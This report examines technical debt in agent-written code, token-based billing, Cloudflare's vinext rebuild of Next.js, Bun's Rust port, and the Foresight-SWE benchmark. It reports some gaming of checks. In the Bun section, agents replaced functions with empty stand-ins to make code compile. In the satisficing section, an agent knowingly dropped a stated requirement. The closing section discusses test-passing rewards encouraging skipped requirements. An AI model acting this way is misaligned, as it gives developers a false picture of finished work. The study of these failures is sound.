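# Hidden technical debt in AI-generated code and the incentives of charging by the token

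## Technical debt, tests and how coding agents are billed

Technical debt is the extra future work created by code that was quick to produce but is hard to change or only partly correct. Programmers have used the term since the 1990s, at first for handwritten code. Much new software now comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that read a codebase, edit files, run commands and tests, and repeat until they judge a task done. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports figures from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. Claude, the company's own model, wrote more than 90% of its code in September 2026, and each engineer was contributing over 45 times the daily volume of 2024. Anthropic does not define what counts as a contribution, and a company that builds a coding agent is not a typical user of one.

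Many vendors charge for these agents by the token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. These vendors earn the same amount per token whether the code is good or bad, and they earn more if the customer then pays for an agent to repair the bad code. How much this matters depends on where the debt comes from and what the customer is paying for.

### Principal, interest and hidden debt

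*The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Ward Cunningham, 1992) describes how a small team at Wyatt Software built a program for managing portfolios of short-term securities. The team started from a working prototype and rewrote the product's mature parts many times. Cunningham compared releasing the first version of a program to "going into debt". Borrowing a little lets a team work faster, provided that it soon repays the loan by rewriting the code. Until then, every minute that programmers spend on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest, and enough debt can bring an engineering organisation to a standstill. The customer may not notice for a long time, because immature code can work well.

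Anderson, Parker and Tan (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI*, divide technical debt into principal, which is the work it would take to modernise the code, and interest, which is the continuing complexity that slows maintenance and raises the risk of failure. Suppose a team saves three days by shipping a rough module that would take four days to fix, and every later change to the module takes half a day longer than it should. After eight changes, the team has lost four days to interest and still needs four days to fix the module. If nobody ever changes the module, the team keeps the three days it saved, so taking on debt can be a sensible decision.

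In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor* (2009), Cunningham said he used "debt" to describe code written with a partial understanding of the problem. He rejected the popular reading that debt means writing code badly now and intending to do it properly later. In his account, programmers ship code that reflects what they currently know, learn from its use, and then refactor it (change its structure but not its behaviour) until it looks as if they had known all along. Repayment depends on the first version being clean enough to show what its writers were thinking. Code from an agent may not meet this condition, because it can be tidy without recording anything that a person on the team thought.

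Anderson and colleagues argue that implementing AI-generated code is often like borrowing at a much higher interest rate. They base this on interviews with people ranging from junior developers to chief information officers, on the trade press and on their own economic modelling. They also cite the firm GitClear's analysis of millions of lines of code from 2020 to 2024, which found an eightfold increase in duplicated blocks. Part of their case is out of date, because several of the developers complained that AI could not see the rest of the codebase, and agents now routinely read it. However, reading a codebase is not enough to establish which of its oddities other people rely on.

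*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, an influential 2015 paper from Google by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, applied the metaphor of technical debt to systems built around machine learning, where behaviour depends on data as well as code. The paper is about software that contains models and appeared years before models wrote much software, but its account of hidden debt also applies to AI-generated code. Debt is hidden when it compounds silently, and it is hard to detect when it lies in the connections between parts of a system, because a reviewer reading one file at a time will not find it.

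"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" gives the example of an "undeclared consumer". A team writes its model's predictions to a log, and engineers elsewhere, short of time, start feeding those predictions into their own systems without telling anyone. The first team doesn't know that changing its model, even to improve it, could now break those systems. In another example, a company changes its product numbers but keeps both the old and new ones as inputs to a model. A year later, somebody deletes the code that supplies the old numbers, which the model still relies on for some products. The most expensive case in the paper is that of the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

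Sculley and colleagues add that a team's speed is not evidence of low technical debt, since the debt's full effects appear only over time. A 45-fold rise in code per engineer calls for the same caution, because it measures the amount of code added but not the later work of maintaining it.

### What the tests leave open

Even a four-line function can hide debt in this way. A specification is a statement of what the software must do, given in words, examples or tests. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) traces very exact specifications back to Bertrand Meyer's "design by contract", in which programmers attach to each piece of code its preconditions (what must be true before it runs), postconditions (what must be true afterwards) and invariants (what must stay true throughout). Everyday requests to an agent are usually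 much looser.

Suppose an online shop asks for a function that returns the average of a product's star ratings, from 1 to 5, rounded to one decimal place. It supplies two tests. Ratings of 4 and 5 must give 4.5, and three ratings of 3 must give 3. The agent writes this:

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    if not ratings:
        return 0
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

Both tests pass, but the agent left out the rounding the shop asked for, and neither test checks it. For ratings of 4, 4 and 5, the function returns 4.333... instead of 4.3. Rounding here is undertested behaviour, meaning required behaviour that tests check too weakly or not at all. A reviewer could catch the mistake by comparing the code with the request, and one more test would prevent it from coming back.

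A product with no ratings is a harder case because the request does not mention it, so whatever the function does there is unspecified behaviour. Without the second and third lines, which return 0, the function would crash on a division by zero. Returning 0 is compatible with the request, but so is returning Python's "no value" marker or stopping with a clear error message. A reviewer therefore has no grounds for calling the 0 wrong, and no test that follows from the specification would fail. Nobody wrote a precondition that the list must not be empty, which would have made the rest of the program responsible for unrated products.

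For months the 0 does no harm, because product pages show no stars until the first review arrives. Then a developer adds a "best rated first" option, and new products sink to the bottom of the list, below products that every buyer rated one star. Another developer hides everything with fewer than two stars, so new products disappear from the shop and cannot collect the reviews that would bring them back. One sentence in the original request would have prevented this, but the repair now takes more than one line, because the sort and the filter have become undeclared consumers of the 0. If the function starts returning "no value" instead, the sorting code crashes, because Python cannot rank "no value" against a number.

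Many human programmers have written the same 0. The argument that agents make the problem worse rests on how people accept their work. Alenezi describes a gap between code that appears to work and code that is correct, and sees the danger in "vibe coding", the practice of accepting AI-written code because it behaves well when tried, without checking it against an explicit contract. Trying the shop's function on a few popular products would not show how it handles an empty list.

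### When nobody knows why

Whoever traces the missing products back to the 0 will want to know whether anyone intended it. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) proposes two further terms for this kind of difficulty. Cognitive debt is the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system, and intent debt is the lack of a written record of the goals, constraints and reasons behind the system. In this scheme, technical debt is in code, cognitive debt is in people, and intent debt is in documents and tests that are missing or out of date. In the shop, the technical debt is the 0 and the code that now relies on it. The team also has cognitive debt, because nobody on it knows how the function treats unrated products, and intent debt, because no document or test records how it should treat them.

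These kinds of debt need different remedies. Refactoring reduces technical debt. For cognitive debt, Storey's recommendations include walkthroughs in which developers explain code they did not write. Intent is best written down when the decision is made, because recovering it later can be difficult or impossible. If an agent wrote the 0, there may be no intent to recover, because no person made the decision.

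Storey came to the idea partly through teaching an entrepreneurship course. By week eight, one student team had stalled, and simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when they went through it together, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. The proposed explanation is that people who write code, even bad code, build at least a partial mental model of it, while people who accept generated code may not. One student team is weak evidence for that, and Storey notes the reasonable objection that managers have always relied on work whose details they do not understand.

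Storey is more hopeful than Anderson and colleagues about AI's effect on technical debt itself. Automated refactoring and test generation could reduce it, even as the other two kinds of debt accumulate faster. The disagreement is partly about definitions. A tidy function that returns the wrong result carries little technical debt if the term means code that is hard to change, but a good deal if it also covers code that is only partly correct. Storey also expects intent debt to raise the cost of running agents, which may use more tokens than expected when nobody has written down the context they need.

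### From turns to a bill

An agent's token use follows from how it works, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent is a program that runs on the developer's machine and sends the language model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the developer's request. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or run the tests. If it returns a tool request, the agent carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message. For billing purposes, each pass through the cycle is a turn, though Bolin calls it an iteration and uses "turn" for the whole exchange from request to final message.

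Codex sends everything again because each of its requests is self-contained. OpenAI lets requests refer back to an earlier response, but Codex does not use this feature, partly so that it can serve customers who do not allow OpenAI to store their data. With every request, the model reads the original instructions, every file it has opened so far, every test log and its own earlier output. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

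Vendors usually set one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher one for those it writes (output). By the estimate in Anthropic's *Pricing*, a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. Take a price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which is what Anthropic charges for the older Claude Sonnet 4. (The newer Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $10.) Let the context, meaning everything the model reads at a turn, start at 10,000 tokens and grow by 2,000 a turn. The model reads 10,000 tokens at the first turn, 12,000 at the second and 48,000 at the twentieth. Over 20 turns the input is

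20 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19) = 200,000 + 380,000 = 580,000 tokens,

which costs $1.74. If the model writes 500 tokens a turn, its 10,000 output tokens add $0.15. Reading therefore makes up 92% of a bill of $1.89, although the context never holds more than 48,000 tokens. The model has read each of them about twelve times on average.

Prompt caching removes most of that cost. The vendor stores the results of processing a prompt and reuses them if the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. On most of its models, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a token for five minutes and a tenth of the normal price to read it back. If the cache works at every turn, the storage price applies once to each of the 48,000 tokens, and the read price applies to the other 532,000.

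| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without caching** | | | |
| Input | 580,000 | $3.00 | $1.74 |
| Output | 10,000 | $15.00 | $0.15 |
| Total | | | $1.89 |
| **With caching** | | | |
| Input stored in the cache | 48,000 | $3.75 | $0.18 |
| Input read from the cache | 532,000 | $0.30 | $0.16 |
| Output | 10,000 | $15.00 | $0.15 |
| Total | | | $0.49 |

Changing the model or the list of tools mid-session loses the caching discount. Bolin mentions an early bug in which Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order and so missed the cache. Even with caching, a long session costs more per turn than a short one. Bolin points out that cache hits make the computation grow in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than to its square, but Anthropic's customers still pay a tenth of the normal price for every old token at every turn. In the example above, forty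 turns cost $1.19 with caching, about 2.4 times as much as twenty.

This calculation does not depend on the quality of the code. The shop pays the same for a function that returns 0 as for one that handles unrated products properly. If it later has an agent investigate what happened to its new products, it pays again. It pays more if tangled code makes the agent open more files or try more fixes, though whether it does needs to be tested by experiment. A vendor paid by the token would then earn more because of its customers' technical debt. Does code written by agents carry more debt than code written by people? If so, does token-based billing reward vendors for it, or do customers remove that reward because they can read their bills and switch suppliers?

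## Cloudflare's vinext, a web framework rebuilt against existing tests

Next.js, a framework for building websites, has thousands of tests, while the shop's rating function had two. In February 2026, an engineering manager at Cloudflare used tests from the Next.js suite to guide an AI model as it rebuilt most of the framework in a week. The copy, vinext, passed its tests, but within days outsiders found that it could show one visitor's private data to another.

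Next.js builds on React, a library for assembling pages from components such as menus and forms. Next.js decides which code handles each web address, prepares pages on the server before they reach the browser, and keeps copies of pages and data in a cache to avoid repeating the work. It also runs middleware, code that examines each request first and can, for example, send logged-out visitors to a login page. Close to half of React developers use Next.js, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, and it runs best on the hosting service of Vercel, the company that makes it.

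Cloudflare sells competing hosting. It had relied on OpenNext, a tool that adapts the output of Next.js to run elsewhere, but new versions of Next.js kept causing extra work. Cloudflare then planned to reimplement Next.js's interface (the functions and file layouts that applications depend on) from scratch, using Vite, a build tool that most other web frameworks already use. Customers could then switch without rewriting their applications. When Cloudflare announced the result on 24 February, the Bytes newsletter issue *Cloudflare rebuilt Next.js on Vite* (2026) described the news as part of the "Petty Olympics" between the two companies.

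### Tests as the specification

*How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes the simple process that Faulkner, the manager, followed. He spent a couple of hours planning the architecture with Claude, then gave it one task at a time, such as a single module of the Next.js interface. Claude wrote the code and tests. If the tests passed, Faulkner merged the change; otherwise, he gave Claude the error messages and let it try again. Other agents reviewed the pull requests (proposed code changes), and further agents handled the review comments. Faulkner regularly had to correct course because some pull requests looked right but did not match what Next.js does. The work took more than 800 sessions and cost about $1,100 in Claude tokens, or less than $1.40 a session.

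Faulkner ported tests directly from Next.js, which he says gave the project "a specification we could verify against mechanically". Together with tests from OpenNext and the ones Claude wrote, they made a suite of over 1,700 small tests and 380 that drive a real browser. He writes that the approach would not have worked nearly as well if Next.js had not been thoroughly documented and tested, if Vite had not handled much of the hard work, or if the newest models could not keep track of a large codebase. One drawback for anyone who documents and tests software carefully, according to a developer quoted by InfoQ (2026), is that the software becomes easier to clone.

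*How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) cites another project that relied on tests in this way, a C compiler that 16 Claude agents wrote for about $20,000, checking their work against an existing compiler test suite. It also notes that the makers of the database SQLite give its code away but require a licence for their most thorough test suite.

Cloudflare said in its launch post that vinext covered 94% of the Next.js 16 interface. That figure measures how much of the interface vinext offers, not how closely each part matches the original in every situation. The post also reported builds up to 4.4 times faster on one test application with 33 routes, using a new version of Vite. With the previous version, the gain was 1.6 times. Faulkner called these results "directional, not definitive" and labelled vinext experimental, with no meaningful traffic at scale so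 far. However, the same post said customers were already running it in production and named CIO.gov, a US government beta site.

### What outsiders found

Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, posted as @rauchg that his company had confirmed seven vulnerabilities in vinext and disclosed them to Cloudflare. Vercel rated two critical, two high, two medium and one low. The security company Hacktron published its own results on 27 February. Its *vinext* (2026) reports that the company's AI tool produced 45 findings overnight. A researcher checked them by hand and dropped the minor ones and false alarms, leaving 24. Many of the 24 share a cause, and a few are of negligible severity.

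The worst flaw could make one visitor's page use another visitor's login session when their requests arrived at the same time. Claude had chosen the simpler of two ways to keep each request's data separate. Another flaw was that vinext's cache ignored the login details in a request, so when an application fetched a user's profile, vinext could serve the first user's profile to everyone. Next.js takes those details into account. In a third group of flaws, the middleware and the code that selects a page interpreted the same web address differently, so a login check could skip a page it should have protected. Hacktron's researcher observes that the code was correct at each layer but the layers were inconsistent with each other.

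Sanglé-Ferrière works at cubic, which sells code review tools. The company ran thousands of agents on vinext for 24 hours and reports hundreds of bugs and security issues, though he describes only one in detail. Login checks written in one style worked during development but silently stopped working in production. cubic sent Cloudflare a fix.

All three companies had something to gain, since Vercel competes with Cloudflare and the other two were advertising products that find such problems. The figure of "hundreds" deserves little weight without a list that others can check. The flaws described in detail are more credible, because Hacktron and Vercel independently reported some of the same ones and Cloudflare changed its code in response.

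### Why the tests passed

A functional test gives the software an input and checks the output. A security requirement is usually that something must never happen, whatever the input, and no list of examples can prove that. Somebody has to think of a failure before they can test for it. The tests for vinext sent one request at a time, so they could not detect that simultaneous visitors shared data. Nobody had written a test with two simultaneous visitors, which might have exposed the problem.

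The developers of a mature framework have already met many such failures, but they record them incompletely. According to Hacktron, the Next.js rule about login details and the cache grew out of incidents in production and appears in neither the documentation nor the tests. In Storey's terms, Next.js had intent debt. This caused its developers little trouble because their own code followed the rule, but it became a problem when Cloudflare rebuilt the framework from its documented interface.

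Next.js did have a test relevant to the flaw that cubic found. Cloudflare chose which tests to port by listing vinext's features and finding tests for each. Middleware already had some, so Cloudflare didn't port a group of tests for what happens when a middleware file lacks the expected parts. This behaviour was undertested, and Cloudflare could correct that by going through the more than 365 test directories in Next.js, but porting all of them would still not have supplied the cache rule.

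Sanglé-Ferrière adds that this style of login check was newer than most models' training data, so the AI "literally couldn't have known about it". That is too strong, because Faulkner watched Claude read the Next.js source code while it tracked down bugs, and it could have looked there for the login check too.

Controlled experiments such as Foresight-SWE test whether agents prevent defects that nobody mentions, but Cloudflare's managers say their agents had to be told what to look for. In an interview for Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard*, the company's chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, said the agents had repeated security mistakes that the developers of Next.js once made. He thought the results would have been much better if the agents had also been told to review every published vulnerability in Next.js and make sure vinext did not share it. When the team later pointed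 the agents to those records, the agents found and fixed the problems immediately.

This explanation is convincing for flaws with a public record, but less so for those that came from vinext's own design. Next.js decodes a web address once and passes the result through every stage, while vinext had five separate entry points that could each treat the address differently. A list of Next.js's past mistakes would not necessarily have led anyone to that problem.

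### How human-written frameworks compare

Hacktron's researcher, who had reason to blame the AI, writes that first versions by human programmers are "just as fragile". Mature software has serious flaws too. In December 2025, two months before vinext, the React team and Vercel patched a vulnerability with the maximum severity score of 10.0. Davidson (2025) had reported it to them and describes it in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*. By mid-November 2026, Next.js (2026) had published 51 security advisories for the year, compared with 14 in 2025. Its developers attribute the rise mainly to AI, which has made old bugs easier to find. Of the 51 vulnerabilities, 43% were in code at least three years old, which today's coding agents cannot have written.

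In May 2026 the React team and Vercel disclosed a dozen vulnerabilities in React and Next.js, including several ways to bypass middleware or corrupt a cache. According to Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026), none of them affected the latest release of vinext. This was partly because vinext lacked some of the features that contained the flaws.

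No human team has built the same framework from the same tests, so we can't tell from these cases whether Claude's first version was worse than a human one would have been. The number of flaws found also depends on how hard people look. But people had less time to look for flaws in vinext. Only 11 days passed between its first commit (saved change) and an announcement that a government site was running it in production. Faulkner estimated that a human team would have needed months or years to get that far. Such a team would probably have run into some of the flaws on the way.

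### Bun's port from Zig to Rust

Three months later, another AI-driven rewrite started from a program's full source code rather than only an interface and a selection of tests. The program was Bun, which runs JavaScript outside the browser and was written mostly in the programming language Zig. Sumner (2026), Bun's creator, explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Zig leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and that mistakes in doing so had caused a steady stream of crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes. Sumner thought that three engineers would need about a year to translate the 535,496 lines of Zig, but up to 64 instances of Claude working at once did it in 11 days. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has owned Bun since December 2025, so his post also promotes his employer's product.

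Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at API prices, the rates that outside customers pay. It is an estimate and not a bill, since Anthropic's staff do not pay for their tokens, as Willison (2026) points out. The agents read 5.9 billion tokens of new input and 72 billion from the cache, and they wrote 690 million. Suppose that a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one and an output token five times as much, as with the older Claude model priced earlier. The total then implies about $10 per million input tokens:

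5,900 × $10 + 72,000 × $1 + 690 × $50 = $59,000 + $72,000 + $34,500 = $165,500.

On these assumptions, about 44% of the cost went on rereading text that the agents had already processed.

The agents translated Bun file by file and kept its structure, which preserved undocumented rules even where no test checked them. Vinext's method could not do this. Two other agents reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught errors that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner also had to intervene. When he told the agents to get the code to compile, they began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, and he had to change the reviewers' instructions to stop it.

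Bun's tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so the team could run the same suite on the new version. The suite makes more than a million checks on each platform Sumner lists, and the team didn't skip or delete any tests. Early on, 972 test files failed, but two days later only 23 did. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions, or things that had worked before and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked a result also did necessary work. Zig always runs such a line, but the Rust version is left out of release builds, so a feature that refreshes pages during development worked in test builds and broke in some released ones. The missing login check in vinext had also affected only production builds. In another case, an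 agent left a placeholder value in the code, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

Bun's team has fixed all 19 regressions, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release. This is a better result than vinext's, but the two counts are not comparable, because Bun's own team counted its regressions, less than two months after the merge, while a competitor and two security-minded vendors searched for vinext's flaws.

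### The cost of making code dependable

The $1,100 for vinext covers the work up to its launch. The first beta came about 20 weeks after the launch post, according to *Cloudflare's vinext project reaches beta 1*, and it still could not prepare static pages in advance, which Next.js can do. Cloudflare later made vinext its recommended way to run Next.js applications on its platform, but still called it a beta and advised owners of existing applications to check compatibility first. Version 1.0 followed on 28 September 2026, and Cloudflare's *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) describes it as "production-ready". Writing most of the framework took a week, and reaching 1.0 took another seven months, some of which went on new features.

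Sumner's $165,000 also covers only the work up to the merge. By July, Bun had gone through 11 more rounds of AI security review, and the team had set up continuous fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

Some of the work of checking vinext fell on people outside Cloudflare. Faulkner told Forrester that the team was "biasing toward merging", knowing there were bugs and trusting the community to solve them. Forrester's analyst defends this by saying that a fix by an agent costs almost nothing. But somebody has to find the flaw first, and users are exposed until then. Hacktron's researcher argues that finding flaws takes more computation than writing the code, because a builder needs one version that works while a defender has to search for every way it could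 fail. Hacktron sells this kind of search, but the reasoning is sound. cubic's thousands of agents may well have used more tokens in a day than Faulkner's 800 sessions did.

Maintaining vinext will probably take tokens too, since Faulkner warned that anyone who works on its code without AI is "going to have a bad time". But maintainers can choose which company's tokens to buy. When Hacktron compared models for finding flaws, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most cost-effective and caught everything the others did. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost the most and missed a lot.

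## Foresight-SWE, a test of whether agents prevent unspecified defects

Vinext is a single project, so it is weak evidence of how often coding agents prevent defects that nobody has mentioned. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measures this with Foresight-SWE, a benchmark of 212 programming tasks from 35 open-source projects. Each task comes from a change that a project accepted and later had to repair. On average, agents completed 60.7% of the tasks as described, but only 14.8% without the defect that the project later had to fix.

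### How Pytest stopped recognising conda

One of these accepted changes was to Pytest, a tool that finds and runs the tests in a Python project. Pytest is supposed to skip virtual environments, which are folders holding a project's outside packages. It recognised them by looking for certain files in a folder called "Scripts" on Windows and "bin" elsewhere. A user reported on Pytest's issue tracker that this failed with a version of Python that uses "bin" on Windows too. The user suggested three solutions, one of which was to drop the old check and look only for a marker file that Python has put in its virtual environments since version 3.3, but added, "Maybe I'm missing something though."

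A contributor made that change, and it passed the tests and a review. However, conda, a popular package manager, creates environments without the marker file. A developer explained in Pytest's *explicitly detect conda envs* (2024) that the old check had recognised these environments only by accident, because it looked for so many files. After the change, Pytest began collecting tests from the packages inside conda environments. By the 23rd day after the merge, users had reported widespread breakage. Two days later, Pytest's developers merged a repair that checks for conda environments explicitly.

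Nobody had written down that Pytest should skip conda environments, so no test failed when it stopped skipping them. Cloudflare had the same problem with the unwritten cache rule in Next.js. The user also suggested looking for the marker file first. If Pytest had kept the old check as a fallback, it would probably still have recognised conda environments.

### Building the 212 tasks

Patel and colleagues searched for pairs of pull requests in which the later one repairs a defect that the earlier one introduced. Sometimes a developer had identified the earlier pull request in a remark such as "broken by" followed by its number. For more than 90% of the pairs, they relied on SZZ, an algorithm that traces the lines a repair changed back to the pull request that wrote them. The search produced 11,609 candidate pairs.

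SZZ often blames the wrong change, because the last person to edit a line is not always the one who broke it. The researchers checked it on 262 repairs for which a maintainer had named the change that caused the defect, and it picked the wrong one in 90. AI judges caught 77 of those 90 errors. The judges also discarded repairs that added features or reversed a deliberate decision because users disliked it, since no agent could be expected to foresee those.

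Next, the researchers rebuilt each project as it stood before and after both pull requests, and ran the tests. They kept a pair only if the repair's tests failed on the code left by the original change, which confirms that the defect was already there. An AI model wrote a description of each original task, and further checks removed descriptions that hinted at the defect or prescribed the approach that caused it. The researchers chose 212 of the 492 remaining pairs. A co-author who had not helped build the benchmark checked a tenth of the pairs and judged about 91% of them sound and the rest debatable.

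An agent receives the description of the task and the project as it was before the original change, but doesn't see the repair or its tests. The resolve rate is the share of tasks in which the agent's code passes all the tests for the original change, including older tests that must keep passing. The foresight resolve rate is the share in which the code also passes all the repair's tests.

### Results for eleven models

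Claude Opus 5 had the highest foresight resolve rate, 24.5%, and Qwen3.5-27B had the lowest, 6.1%. These rates count every failure on a stated task as a foresight failure too, and three of the models completed only 18% to 25% of the stated tasks. Agents avoided the later defect in about a quarter of the tasks they completed (14.8 ÷ 60.7), and Opus 5 did so in just under a third. Qwen3.8 Flash Next completed the most stated tasks, 92.0%, but its foresight resolve rate was 20.8%, lower than that of Opus 5.

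All eleven models failed one task because of a defect that takes one line to fix. A Python library lets users supply a function that alters the list of fields in a class. The task was to run that function before the library checks the order of the fields, instead of afterwards. Many users' functions return a generator, a sequence that Python can read only once. After this change, the library reads the generator twice and finds nothing the second time. The fix copies the sequence into a form that Python can reread.

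The agents could usually fix these defects when told what was wrong. Given a description of the defect and the code that contained it, five models fixed 91.2% on average, but their average foresight resolve rate was 19.9%. Fixing a known defect is a smaller job than completing the original task while avoiding the defect, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it, so the main difficulty seems to be noticing the problem. Agents did worse on defects that silently give a wrong answer (12.5%) than on those that raise an error (18.5%).

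### Asking agents to look ahead

Patel and colleagues tried two ways to get three of the models to notice more. With a "proactive prompt", they told the agent to forecast edge cases by reading how other code uses the part it was changing, but to stay within the scope of the request. For "self-review", they ran the review command built into Claude Code or Codex after the agent finished, and the agent then fixed the problems the review found.

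| | Stated task resolved | Later defect also avoided |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | | |
| No extra instruction | 84.4% | 18.4% |
| Proactive prompt | 82.5% | 31.6% |
| Self-review | 69.8% | 24.1% |
| Both | 70.3% | 32.5% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | | |
| No extra instruction | 77.8% | 24.5% |
| Proactive prompt | 75.5% | 32.5% |
| Self-review | 68.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 64.6% | 35.8% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | | |
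| No extra instruction | 59.9% | 17.0% |
| Proactive prompt | 44.8% | 13.7% |
| Self-review | 57.1% | 18.4% |
| Both | 42.5% | 14.2% |

The proactive prompt raised foresight by 13.2 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.0 for Opus 5, but the share of stated tasks each model completed fell by about two points. The prompt lowered both measures for Sonnet 5.

According to the paper's introduction, code review did not improve foresight, but the detailed results contradict this. Self-review raised the foresight rate of all three models, though for Sonnet 5 the gain was only three tasks out of 212. In the introduction, an 11.3-point gain for Opus 5 is also attributed to prompting, but in the results that gain came from self-review. Self-review did have a drawback for GPT-5.6 Sol, which avoided the later defect in 12 more tasks but completed 31 fewer of the stated tasks.

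One task from aiohttp, a Python library for web requests, shows how this trade-off can arise. In the original change, the developers treated closing a connection as the same as releasing it, and the repair separated the two again. Opus 5 made the same mistake when it had no extra instructions. It avoided the mistake with the proactive prompt, but it also tidied up other code and so failed the tests for the stated task.

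Even at its best, Opus 5 avoided far fewer defects than the 91.5% it could fix when told about them. The foresight rate does not penalize needless defensive code, so some of the improvement may have come with extra code to maintain. Customers who pay by the token also pay for the additional checking.

### The cost of finding out late

Half of the defects in Foresight-SWE lasted at least 88 days from the original change to the repair. The mean was 158 days, and the longest took more than three years. The median repair edited 15 lines in one file, compared with 99 lines in three files for the original change. An AI judge estimated that a developer could write 59% of the repairs in under 15 minutes, but only 22% of the original changes.

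Those 15 minutes start once somebody knows what to fix. Before that, a user has to run into the failure and report it, and a developer has to find the cause. Patel and colleagues give some idea of this work with figures from Django, a framework for building websites in Python. Between August 2021 and August 2026, its developers fixed 947 reported bugs, about one every two days. The median bug involved four people and five comments, and took 5.3 days from report to fix. For the 22% that took more than a month, the median was 121 days.

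The Django figures count from the bug report, while the 88 days count from the merge, so the two medians suggest that most of the delay comes before anyone reports the defect. This is only a rough comparison, because the Django figures cover all of its fixed bugs, including those that nobody has traced to an earlier change. Part of the delay may also be harmless, because the faulty code has not yet been released. Pytest's faulty change was unreleased for most of its 25 days, since version 8.3.0 came out on 20 July 2024 and the repair followed on 24 July, according to the release notes copied in *Update dependency pytest to v8*.

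Once the software is in use, delay can make a defect harder to repair, as it did with the online shop's use of 0 for unrated products. Silent defects are especially likely to last long enough for this to happen, and 129 of the 212 defects were silent. Nobody has estimated what these delays cost. Counts of days and participants don't measure the hours people spent on the repair or the harm to the users who encountered the defect first.

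### Agents compared with people

These results do not show whether agents are more or less careful than people. Patel and colleagues chose only changes in which the original developers and reviewers had missed the defect, so those developers would score zero by construction, compared with the agents' 14.8%. The selection left out changes whose developers foresaw a problem and dealt with it, and agents might have missed some of those problems. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same randomly chosen tasks, then search both sets of code equally hard for defects.

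The scores may also be somewhat too high or too low. The projects are public, so a model could have seen the repair during training, which would inflate its score. But the repair's tests check for the behavior the maintainers chose, so an agent that handled the case in another reasonable way may fail them. The AI judges removed tests that depended on arbitrary details, but some may remain. Each agent made only one change, so the benchmark does not cover errors carried across successive tasks.

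### Correct options that agents reject

An agent may think of a necessary behaviour and still leave it out. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that consider a choice that meets a requirement, then settle for one that does not because they find some reason to accept it. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's term for taking an option that is good enough.

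One Foresight-SWE task concerned cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. If some fields failed to convert, the new feature had to let users supply fresh data for them "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had already converted. The agent, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered applying the fresh data only to the failed fields, which was correct. It rejected this approach because it would have lost some of the original error messages, which nobody had asked it to keep. Instead, it merged all the fresh data with the old, which let new values overwrite fields that had already converted. In its reasoning, it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests.

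In other cases, an agent assumed a situation would never arise, accepted a weaker version of a requirement, or thought two requirements conflicted. When Wang and Zhang asked agents about such choices before they wrote any code, GPT-5.6 Luna reported at least one in 61 of 113 tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. These counts include cases where the agent had not yet decided, and they are based on the agents' reports, not on whether the finished code was wrong.

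Asking an agent to look for its own mistakes helped little, because it had already accepted its choice. Wang and Zhang had more success when they changed the agent's role, telling it that the task's maintainers wanted advice on revising the description and asking where it had departed from that description. They then told the agent that the message had not come from the maintainers and had it check each choice against the original description. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate rose from 44.3% to 50.2%, with a 39% increase in cost per task. DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate rose from 53.3% to 57.1%, while its token cost fell by 14% because the agent needed fewer steps.

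All of these requirements were stated in the task. An agent that disregards a written requirement could plausibly also disregard an unwritten edge case, but Wang and Zhang did not test this.

### Rewards for passing tests

Training may also discourage foresight. Developers often train coding models by rewarding them when their code passes tests. Two versions of the shop's rating function that pass the same two tests would earn the same reward, even if only one rounds its answer. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *TESTJACK* that agents may therefore recognise an implied requirement and still skip it. They add that the instructions built into coding agents often call for minimal changes. They offer both points as explanations but did not measure either effect. The Foresight-SWE results are consistent with the explanation about training, because agents that looked further ahead often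 failed more of the stated tests, which would have lowered their reward in such training.

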